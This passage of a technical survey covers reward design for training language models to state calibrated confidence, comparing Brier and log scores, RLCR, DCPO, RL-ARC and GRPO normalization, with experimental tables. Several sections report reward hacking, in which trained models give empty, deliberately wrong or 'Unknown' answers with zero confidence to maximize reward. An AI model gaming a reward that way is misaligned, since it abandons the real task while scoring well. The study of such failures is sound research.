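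The Brier score barely penalizes some large relative errors about rare events. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the model states 1 in 100,000. On average, this error adds about 0.000001 per forecast to the Brier penalty and 0.0036 to the log penalty. Stating 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01 and 0.02. Training with the Brier score on both kinds of question therefore provides almost no incentive to correct the first error. Stating 100% for events that happen 99% of the time also adds only 0.0001 per forecast to the Brier penalty, so some overconfidence near 0% and 100% can survive training.

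Rare events are slow to learn under either score, because the two forecasts get clearly different scores only when the event happens, about once in a thousand questions. Under the log score, that one result can outweigh many ordinary results in the same batch.

Trainers often limit the penalty by clipping the stated probability. With a floor of 1%, the largest penalty is 4.6. But every forecast below 1% then gets the same score as 1%, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish 1 in 200 from 1 in 100,000, and the log score loses its advantage on events rarer than the floor. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids infinite penalties in a similar way. Its models state a whole number from 0 to 100, and the program adds 0.5 and divides by 101, so the lowest possible probability is 1/202.

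### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A proper score alone doesn't ensure accurate answers when the model also chooses the answer it is judging. Under a pure Brier reward, an answer with an honestly stated probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible reward. When Damani and colleagues continued training an RLVR model on the Brier reward alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, for an accuracy of 0 and an ECE of 0. A forecaster of outside events can't exploit the reward this way, because it can't choose whether the event happens.

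Their solution, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.04 at 20%.

For any given answer, the added point doesn't depend on q, so stating the true probability is still best. Doing so earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, which is now less than the average for any answer with some chance of being right.

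This works because the Brier penalty is bounded. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for stating q when the answer is right, S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong, and λ the reward for a correct answer. An honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate

$$\lambda-\left[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\right]$$

If this rate is negative anywhere, the model can gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness (λ = 1) is enough to prevent this. For the log score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed λ is enough. For example, with λ = 1 and an answer that is 40% likely to be right, a model that reports 40% has an expected reward of 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27. It would get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0%.

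Damani and colleagues tested this in a small game of chance. The model saw up to five random draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then predicted the next draw and stated its confidence. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Training used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. After 10,000 examples, the model trained with the log score gave the invalid answer almost every time. The model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. Because each label was a single random draw, this is direct evidence that training on single noisy outcomes need not cause overconfidence.

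The main experiments used the same update, with 32 rollouts per question. One model trained on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs used in the right-or-wrong experiments above, and another trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with models trained on the two rewards. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
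|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, trained task | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, trained task | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the trained tasks with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, it roughly halved the ECE compared with right-or-wrong training, but the remaining errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are still large. When the HotpotQA model gave several mutually exclusive answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. The gain also depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.38 for right-or-wrong training, but only 0.23 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.36.

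The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyze uncertainty. Without the analysis at test time, the RLCR model's ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. The right-or-wrong model did worse even with the analysis, at 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to read the right-or-wrong model's solutions and predict whether they were correct. This came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it needed a second 7-billion-parameter model.

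### Calibrating the probability of the answer itself

RLCR scores a probability that the model writes down. A trainer can instead calibrate the probability with which the model picks its answer. Suppose the model samples one option from a fixed list. If it samples option a, which had probability p_a, it earns a reward of c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. An option sampled with probability 0.9 therefore earns 0.1 if it is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong.

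Averaged over the options the model might sample, the policy gradient is

$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\log p_a=\sum_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(c_a-p_a)^2$$

The first equality holds because p_a∇log p_a equals ∇p_a, and the second follows from the chain rule. The sum on the right is the Brier score over all the options, so the average update follows half the negative gradient of the Brier score.

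In the earlier example, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. Subtracting the model's own probability of each answer from the reward for that answer makes the average push on a, the probability of answering A, equal to (0.6 − a) − (0.4 − (1 − a)) = 1.2 − 2a. This is zero at a = 0.6, so the reward now favors calibration instead of certainty.

The program must treat p_a in the reward as a fixed number, as an ordinary policy gradient does. Differentiating the whole expected reward, Σ p_a(c_a − p_a), gives a different optimum, which in the example is 55% and underconfident.

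A model that can calculate the probabilities of all the options at once can be trained without sampling answers. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, design a model that answers fixed questions about documents, such as which office should handle a court notice. When they know the right answer, they train the model directly on a proper score, which they say reaches the same optimum as the policy gradient without its variance. This is harder with a model that reasons before answering, because the identity then applies to the answer's probability after one particular piece of reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues found that this probability was nearly always close to 1.

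### Separate updates, softer targets and extra penalties

RLCR gives the whole rollout one reward, so a poorly calibrated confidence can count against good reasoning. Suppose the average reward in a group is 0.5. A rollout that reaches the right answer but states 20% confidence earns only 0.36, so the update makes its correct reasoning less likely. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration and proposes DCPO, which optimizes the two separately. The paper reports much better calibration with no loss of reasoning performance.

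DCPO's confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper score. It would favor stated confidences of 0% or 100% if accuracy were measured from single outcomes. Smoothing brings the target closer to the true frequency, so the method depends on how well the smoothing works.

Separating the updates doesn't always help. In one comparison, Damani and colleagues started from an RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence statement. The model kept its accuracy, at 62.0%, but its ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 elsewhere, worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. They suggest that RLVR may leave a poor starting point for this training, or that learning to answer and to state confidence together improves both skills.

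Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, also keep the answers fixed but replace the 0-or-1 label with an estimated probability of error. For each question, they sample several answers from the untrained model and measure how much the meanings differ. They convert this spread into a probability of error with a curve fitted on questions with known answers. The reward depends on how far the model's stated uncertainty is from this target, and any statement within 5 percentage points gets the maximum.

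On trivia questions like those in training, the ECE was 0.072 with these targets and 0.157 with a Brier reward. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, it was 0.03 with these targets and 0.33 with the Brier reward. The Brier model was slightly better at assigning more uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones, so its main weakness was the scale of its numbers. This comparison doesn't show that these targets beat RLCR, because the Brier model trained on fixed answers and had no reward for correctness.

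The targets may also work less well for chance events, because they are based on disagreement among the model's answers. A model may give the same answer every time to a question whose outcome is 60% luck. The fitted curve would then give that question the same target as an easy fact that the model also answers the same way every time.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps the RLCR reward and asks the model for a second number, r, its confidence in its reasoning. It subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward if the answer is right, and a multiple of r² if it is wrong. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy and ECE on mathematics tests.

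| Model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, and RL-ARC recovered over half of that loss. On other subjects, RL-ARC lowered the ECE of the two Qwen models to 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for RLCR. When Lee and Lee tried the penalties one at a time with Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from the penalty for wrong answers.

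But the RL-ARC reward is no longer proper. If both multiples are 1, the model does best by setting r to pq, and the two penalties then average p(1 − p)q². This lowers the confidence that earns the most expected reward from p to p/(1 + p(1 − p)). For an answer that is 50% likely to be right, the model earns the most by stating 40%. Some of RL-ARC's advantage may therefore come from lowering the stated confidence of models that were already overconfident, and the same reward could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

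When a question has several possible outcomes, a single answer with one confidence leaves out much of the forecast. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) reward a model for listing several answers, each with its own probability, and average the Brier penalty over the list. On a medical dataset with three diagnoses per case, their model scored 0.77 on a measure of correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by an ordinary RLCR model. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer.

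### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

An agent takes many actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed, and scored each statement against the final result. In live training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. All the steps of an attempt share one outcome, so they give only one independent label.

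Every calibration reward in the live training also included a bonus for keeping confidence away from the extremes or spreading it out. One version added 0.1 × 4q(1 − q), where q is the stated probability, so the bonus was largest at 50%. With this bonus, a model earns the most reward by stating 79% when the true chance is 90%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the Brier score would have worked alone.

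Hathidara also compared six rewards on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop, and scored each by AUROC, the probability that a step from a successful attempt has a higher stated confidence than a step from a failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping confidence intervals, and Hathidara concludes that having a calibration reward matters more than its form. The update rule made a clearer difference, and RLOO did better than GRPO in both runs.

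AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can't show whether the six rewards calibrate equally well. One of them, absolute error, favors statements of 0% and 100% and still scored 0.84. The number of steps taken and the length of the output also carry much of the same information as the trained confidence. A predictor that used only those two reached 0.80 on WebShop and beat the trained confidence in the other two environments.

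### Where calibration rewards fail

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared which rewards lead a model to give up on questions. For proper scores, they derive the requirement that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. RLCR just meets this requirement, since both answers earn 0 at a confidence of 0. If the Brier penalty has a weight of 2, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model then earns more on average by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With one point for correctness and a log score of weight 1, the threshold is about 65%.

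The table shows accuracy after training Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of math problems, and this version of HotpotQA is missing some source paragraphs.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
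| Correctness and log, weight 1 | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 74.8% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | 74.3% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 74.6% | 22.6% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

The failures mostly match what the theory predicts. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where the model more often had a low chance of being right. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. But training with a bad incentive doesn't always cause these failures. The same reward barely affected accuracy on BigMath, even on hard problems. Damani and colleagues saw no collapse when they used the log score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

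A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good results either. The Brier-log hybrid gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is proper and satisfies the requirement, but accuracy on medium DeepMath problems was 17 percentage points lower than when training rewarded correctness alone. The hybrid penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly than RLCR does. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR.

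Tan and colleagues also tested whether the choice of proper score can push models toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Two proper scores can have the same optimum but differ in how they penalize errors above and below it. If the penalty for overstating a probability by 20 points is smaller than the penalty for understating it by 20 points, a model that hasn't fully learned the right probability may state one that is too high. Models trained with such scores tended to be more overconfident, and models trained with the opposite kind were less so. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often gave answers in an invalid format. All of the questions had fixed answers, so the comparison doesn't test how the scores affect models when outcomes depend partly on luck.

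### Choosing the score, the weight and a rule for unreadable output

For questions where the model chooses the answer, the best-supported starting point is to give one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty. For outside events, the Brier penalty alone is enough. The log score makes more sense when the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, provided the floor on stated probabilities is below the probabilities of interest.

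The Brier penalty should have a weight of at most 1 when a correct answer earns one point, and there is a case for a lower weight. If a model states its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward under RLCR is p², which rises very slowly with p on hard questions. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under right-or-wrong scoring, but only 0.0075 under RLCR. Halving the penalty's weight to 0.5 increases that gain to 0.029. The optimal confidence is the same at any positive weight, but a lower weight weakens the incentive to state it. The small reward for improving on hard questions may explain some of the accuracy that RLCR loses on difficult mathematics, though none of these experiments tested this.

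A log score with a floor can also be safe at a low enough weight. If the lowest possible probability is ε, the weight should be at most 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε). For a floor of 1%, the limit is 0.22. Tan and colleagues used 0.19, and accuracy on every dataset stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

Unreadable output should score low enough that producing it is never the model's best choice. A pure Brier reward gives valid forecasts between −1 and 0, so if unreadable output scores 0, the model can do best by breaking the format. An honest forecaster's expected reward is never below −0.25, so unreadable output should score below that. Hathidara instead treats a missing confidence as 50% and withholds a format reward of 0.2. Stating an honest confidence earns at least as much on average as stating 50%, so a model that leaves it out loses at least 0.2 on average.

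The same default can distort the evaluation. Before training, only 8% of the agent's outputs on WebShop contained a readable confidence, so most of the confidences scored were the default 50%. After training with any of the six calibration rewards, every output did. Part of the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to between 0.82 and 0.88 therefore came from learning the format, so evaluators need to report the share of readable outputs with the calibration score.

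## Turning rewards into training updates

A reward that favors honest probabilities can still produce overconfident forecasts, because the model learns from advantages rather than directly from rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.70 and 0.95. The reward is the negative Brier score, which is highest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. The table shows how GRPO computes the advantage of the 0.95 forecast, first subtracting the group's mean reward and then dividing by the group's standard deviation.

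| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.70 | Reward for 0.95 | Advantage of 0.95, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.95, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | −0.0900 | −0.0025 | +0.044 | +1 |
| No | 0.3 | −0.4900 | −0.9025 | −0.206 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.2100 | −0.2725 | −0.031 | +0.4 |

After the first step, the 0.95 forecast has an expected advantage of −0.031, so training correctly makes it less likely. The forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses almost five times as much when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size. With two rollouts, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so the forecast with the higher reward always gets +1 and the other gets −1. The 0.95 forecast gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its expected advantage becomes +0.4 and training makes it more likely. Some programs use the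 sample formula for the standard deviation, which lowers the expected advantage to +0.28 but doesn't correct its sign.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that with two rollouts, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. For an event with probability p, the higher of two forecasts has an expected advantage of 2p − 1, whatever the two numbers are. If p is 0.70 and the forecasts are 0.70 and 0.71, the expected advantage of 0.71 is −0.00005 before dividing by the standard deviation and +0.4 after. Training therefore pushes forecasts toward 100% for any event that is more likely than not, even though the reward is a proper score.

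### How normalization reweights the outcomes

All the rollouts in a group share the outcome of one event, and GRPO's divisor depends on what that outcome was. Bereket and Leskovec derive the effect for large groups. Let r(q, 1) be the reward for stating q if the event happens and r(q, 0) the reward if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the model's average rewards in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations of the rewards within a group. The expected advantage of stating q is then approximately

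$$\frac{p\,[r(q,1)-\mu_1]}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)\,[r(q,0)-\mu_0]}{\sigma_0}$$

Without the two denominators, this would be the true advantage. With them, the update is the one that would be correct for an event with probability

$$p'=\frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1+(1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

If σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, p′ equals p and the division changes only the size of the update. But the two spreads differ whenever the forecasts cluster away from 50%. Around 70%, the slope of the Brier reward is 0.6 in magnitude after a "yes" and 1.4 after a "no", so the rewards are spread 2.33 times as widely after a "no". GRPO divides the penalties for overstatement by this larger spread, so the event's odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and p′ is 84%.

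This creates a feedback loop. Once the forecasts have moved to 84%, the same calculation gives a p′ of 93%, and then 97%. The odds of p′ always equal the odds of the event multiplied by the odds of the current forecasts. So wherever the forecasts start, they rise if the event is more likely than not, fall if it is less likely than not, and stay the same only if its probability is exactly 50%.

Switching to another proper score doesn't help. Bereket and Leskovec simulated the effect for the log and Brier scores and expected it for strictly proper scores in general. The argument below assumes tightly clustered forecasts and a smooth score. Under a proper score, the average upward and downward pushes cancel when the forecast equals the true probability p. Ignoring sign, p times the slope after a "yes" then equals (1 − p) times the slope after a "no". So at a forecast q, the slope after a "no"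 divided by the slope after a "yes" is q/(1 − q), and σ₀/σ₁ is the same, whichever proper score the trainer uses.

In large groups, the distortion is weak at the start of training if the forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, because the rewards then vary by the same amount whichever outcome occurs. In simulations with groups of 1,000, Bereket and Leskovec found that the normalized advantages were close to the true ones when forecasts were spread this way. The distortion grew as the forecasts clustered, even around the true probability. In groups of two rollouts, the distortion is present from the first step.

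*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a different reward, a bonus for varied answers. It finds that normalization moves the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and that this shift doesn't consistently grow or shrink as groups get larger. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with groups of four and eight ended within 0.01 of the calculated settling points.

### Tests on artificial and laboratory data

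Bereket and Leskovec tested the algorithms on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category its own chance of a "yes", and drew one answer for each question. The model was a simple table that learned which of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, to output for each category. They also trained Qwen3-4B on the CRISPR gene-silencing experiments, with four rollouts per question. Both tests used the log score.

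The table shows the results, with AUROC again measuring how well the forecasts separate "yes" cases from "no" cases.

| Algorithm | Artificial data, ECE | Artificial data, AUROC | CRISPR, ECE | CRISPR, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

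On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO forecast 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for every category above it, the most extreme forecasts available. Treated as yes-or-no answers, these forecasts were right 75.1% of the time with 99% confidence, and that gap is the measured ECE of 0.239. The AUROC fell because the model no longer distinguished a 60% category from a 90% one. Accuracy was the same for all four algorithms, since moving a forecast from 70% to 99% doesn't change which side of 50% it is on.

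The CRISPR result agrees with the theory, but Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO late in training, and its score on validation data had begun to drop early. They tested it at the same late point as the other models to see where it would converge. Someone who stopped training at the best validation score would probably have seen less overconfidence.

They also tested clipping, which PPO introduced and GRPO adopted. Trainers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts to save computation, so the model being updated drifts from the one that produced them. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. This biases the policy gradient, so it could distort forecasts too. On the artificial data, the researchers made ten updates per batch and tried limits of 20% and 0.1%. The ECE stayed at or below 0.008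 for PPO, RLOO, and GRPO without the division, and stayed at 0.239 for standard GRPO. All the CRISPR models were also trained with clipping, with eight updates per batch.

### Forecasts of real events

Turtel and colleagues found the same problem on Polymarket questions, using the Brier score and four rollouts per question. When they trained with standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One response included the line "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without GRPO's division, 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges.

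These shares alone don't prove that the first model was overconfident or that the second was calibrated, because some events on Polymarket are close to certain and a good forecaster should say so. The forecasts of exactly 0 are stronger evidence of overconfidence, because the model gave them to events that were unlikely but possible, such as Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

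The model trained without the division also produced some responses that switched between English and Chinese or broke into ungrammatical fragments. A Brier reward depends only on the final number, so it does not discourage nonsense in the text before it. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for non-English passages, random strings and missing explanations, and extended the training set to about 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated. With these changes, gibberish became less common but did not disappear, and 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

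The table compares the final models on 1,265 later questions. ReMax subtracts a learned baseline from each reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. The ReMax ensemble combines seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, ensemble | 0.190 | 0.062 |
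| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained forecasters had better Brier scores and lower ECEs than the model they started from, even though each training question was scored against a single outcome. Both also had better Brier scores than o1, but the difference was statistically significant only for the ensemble, not for GRPO without the division. Both were still well behind the market.

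### More than two outcomes

Normalization need not cause overconfidence when a question has several possible outcomes. Ye and colleagues show that for an outcome k with true probability p_k, the update favors a probability proportional to

$$\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's forecasts if k happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result holds for large groups whose rollouts all have the same evidence. Weight shifts from outcomes with a wide spread of rewards to those with a narrow spread.

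The examples below all start from true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with ε close to zero.

| Standard deviations for the three outcomes | Probabilities favored by the update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 67%, 20%, 13% | Sharper |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 33%, 40%, 27% | Flatter, with a new favorite |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 42%, 25%, 33% | Shifted toward the third outcome |

If the more likely outcomes always have the smaller standard deviations, as in the first row, the forecast can only become sharper. Forecasts did become sharper in the experiments. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in the other. Each group had 16 rollouts. They compared 3,188 forecasts from each model after 39 training steps. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over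 all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores in the previous table.

| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Invalid forecasts with the division | Invalid forecasts without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the log reward and the division therefore made the model worse than it was before training, and slightly worse than equal probabilities.

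Part of the difference under the Brier reward comes from invalid forecasts, which each receive the worst possible score, 2. Excluding them, the Brier scores are about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it, so invalid forecasts account for roughly half the gap. Under the log reward, they explain almost none of it. Ye and colleagues also compared only the cases where both models gave valid forecasts, and found significantly better scores without the division under both rewards. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The models trained with the division were more confident, and their worse Brier scores came mostly from poorer calibration rather than from a weaker ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

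Each setting had only one training run, so the confidence intervals cover variation between events but not between runs. The theory also applies only approximately to this system, because the rollouts in a group search for news separately and may find different evidence. Still, the effect had the same direction under both rewards. The full system, trained without the division, improved on the untrained model, lowering the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raising accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%.

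### The case for normalization

Normalization became popular in mathematics, where it can speed up learning. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain it as a way to choose a suitable step size for each question. A large step can overshoot when the objective curves sharply, so sharper curves require smaller steps. They prove that the variance of a question's rewards limits this curvature, so lower variance allows a larger step. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 for a question the model answers correctly half the time, and 0.14 for one it answers correctly 2% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the step for the first question and multiplies it by about seven for the second.

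In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, normalized and unnormalized training performed similarly for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, training accuracy was higher with normalization, by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, but this lead later narrowed. Normalization made no clear difference with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions.

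This argument assumes that each question has one correct answer and that every reward is 0 or 1. Normalization then changes how much weight a question gets, but not the average direction of its update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √s instead of the average of s, where s is the success rate on a question. A small improvement on a question with a 5% success rate therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at 50%. In forecasting, however, normalization changes the balance between the "yes" and "no" outcomes of the same question, and changing the step size can't correct that.

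Even in mathematics, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't consistently help. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants of GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and a variant without the division, which also treated response length differently, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Normalization also doesn't remove the bias in the advantages that remain when a trainer discards groups in which all the rollouts succeed or all fail. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation only rescales this bias.

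Two other experiments are better reasons for caution about removing the division. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With standard GRPO, the model produced the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, averaged over five runs, although it still learned to make correct calls. GDPO's method, which normalizes the two rewards separately before combining them, reached 80.66%.

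In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on FrozenLake, a game in which a character crosses slippery ice and may slide in an unintended direction. GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9%, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both the division by each group's standard deviation and an adjustment for response length, reached 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, the experiment can't show which one lowered the success rate on FrozenLake. PPO reached 67.0% on FrozenLake without dividing by each group's standard deviation, so that step isn't necessary for learning the game.

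### When the spread of rewards is mostly noise

The usefulness of the standard deviation depends on what makes the rewards differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as the response's true quality plus an independent error. The variance within a group is then approximately

$$\sigma^2\approx\text{variance of true quality}+\text{variance of the errors}$$

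Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 0.01 in another, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. The second group would contribute much smaller updates without the division, but with it both groups contribute updates of the same typical size, even though 99% of the variance in the second group is error. The division does harm by giving groups that contain almost no information as much influence as the others. It doesn't make any single group noisier, since it scales quality and error by the same factor.

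Li and colleagues found this pattern when a learned reward model scored the responses of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the division raised Llama's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. It made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. The errors here came from the reward model's scores, but independent luck in real-world outcomes adds variance to a group's rewards in the same way.

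Wang and colleagues show that such luck can make reward variance a poor guide to which questions are useful for training. They trained models on the game FrozenLake at different levels of randomness, with and without a filter that kept only the starting positions where the model's rewards varied most, on the theory that the model learns most from these. Success fell as randomness increased, with or without the filter. The filter clearly helped at 0–50% randomness, but its advantage disappeared at 80–100%, where most of the variation in reward no longer reflected how well the model played.

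They also propose a check that needs only one batch of rollouts. For each question, the trainer calculates the variance of the rewards, then divides the standard deviation of these variances by their mean. A high ratio means that some questions separate good attempts from bad ones much better than others. In two settings of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with no randomness, the ratios were 1.29 and 1.16, and filtering raised success by 4.6 and 3.2 percentage points. On FrozenLake the ratio was 0.33, and filtering lowered success by 5 points. Three settings are too few to set a threshold for when to filter.

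When all the rollouts in a group forecast the same event, their rewards differ only because their forecasts do, so the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the forecasts converge. Normalization then magnifies the small differences that remain. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme case in agents that rarely succeed. If every rollout fails, a tiny additional reward may be the only difference between them, and normalization turns it into a full-sized advantage. The same could happen to a forecaster if all its rollouts stated 70% and their rewards differed only by a small bonus for style or length.

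### Settings and warning signs

For forecasts scored against single outcomes, the best-supported choice is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. RLOO and PPO are also reasonable, but implementations of them may still scale the advantages. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that many PPO programs normalize advantages across each batch. Using a single divisor for a large, mixed batch treats "yes" and "no" outcomes alike, so it shouldn't bias the forecasts as GRPO's division does. But it keeps updates large even when the model has little left to learn, which magnifies noise. In the paper's mathematics experiments, removing the normalization improved performance on validation problems.

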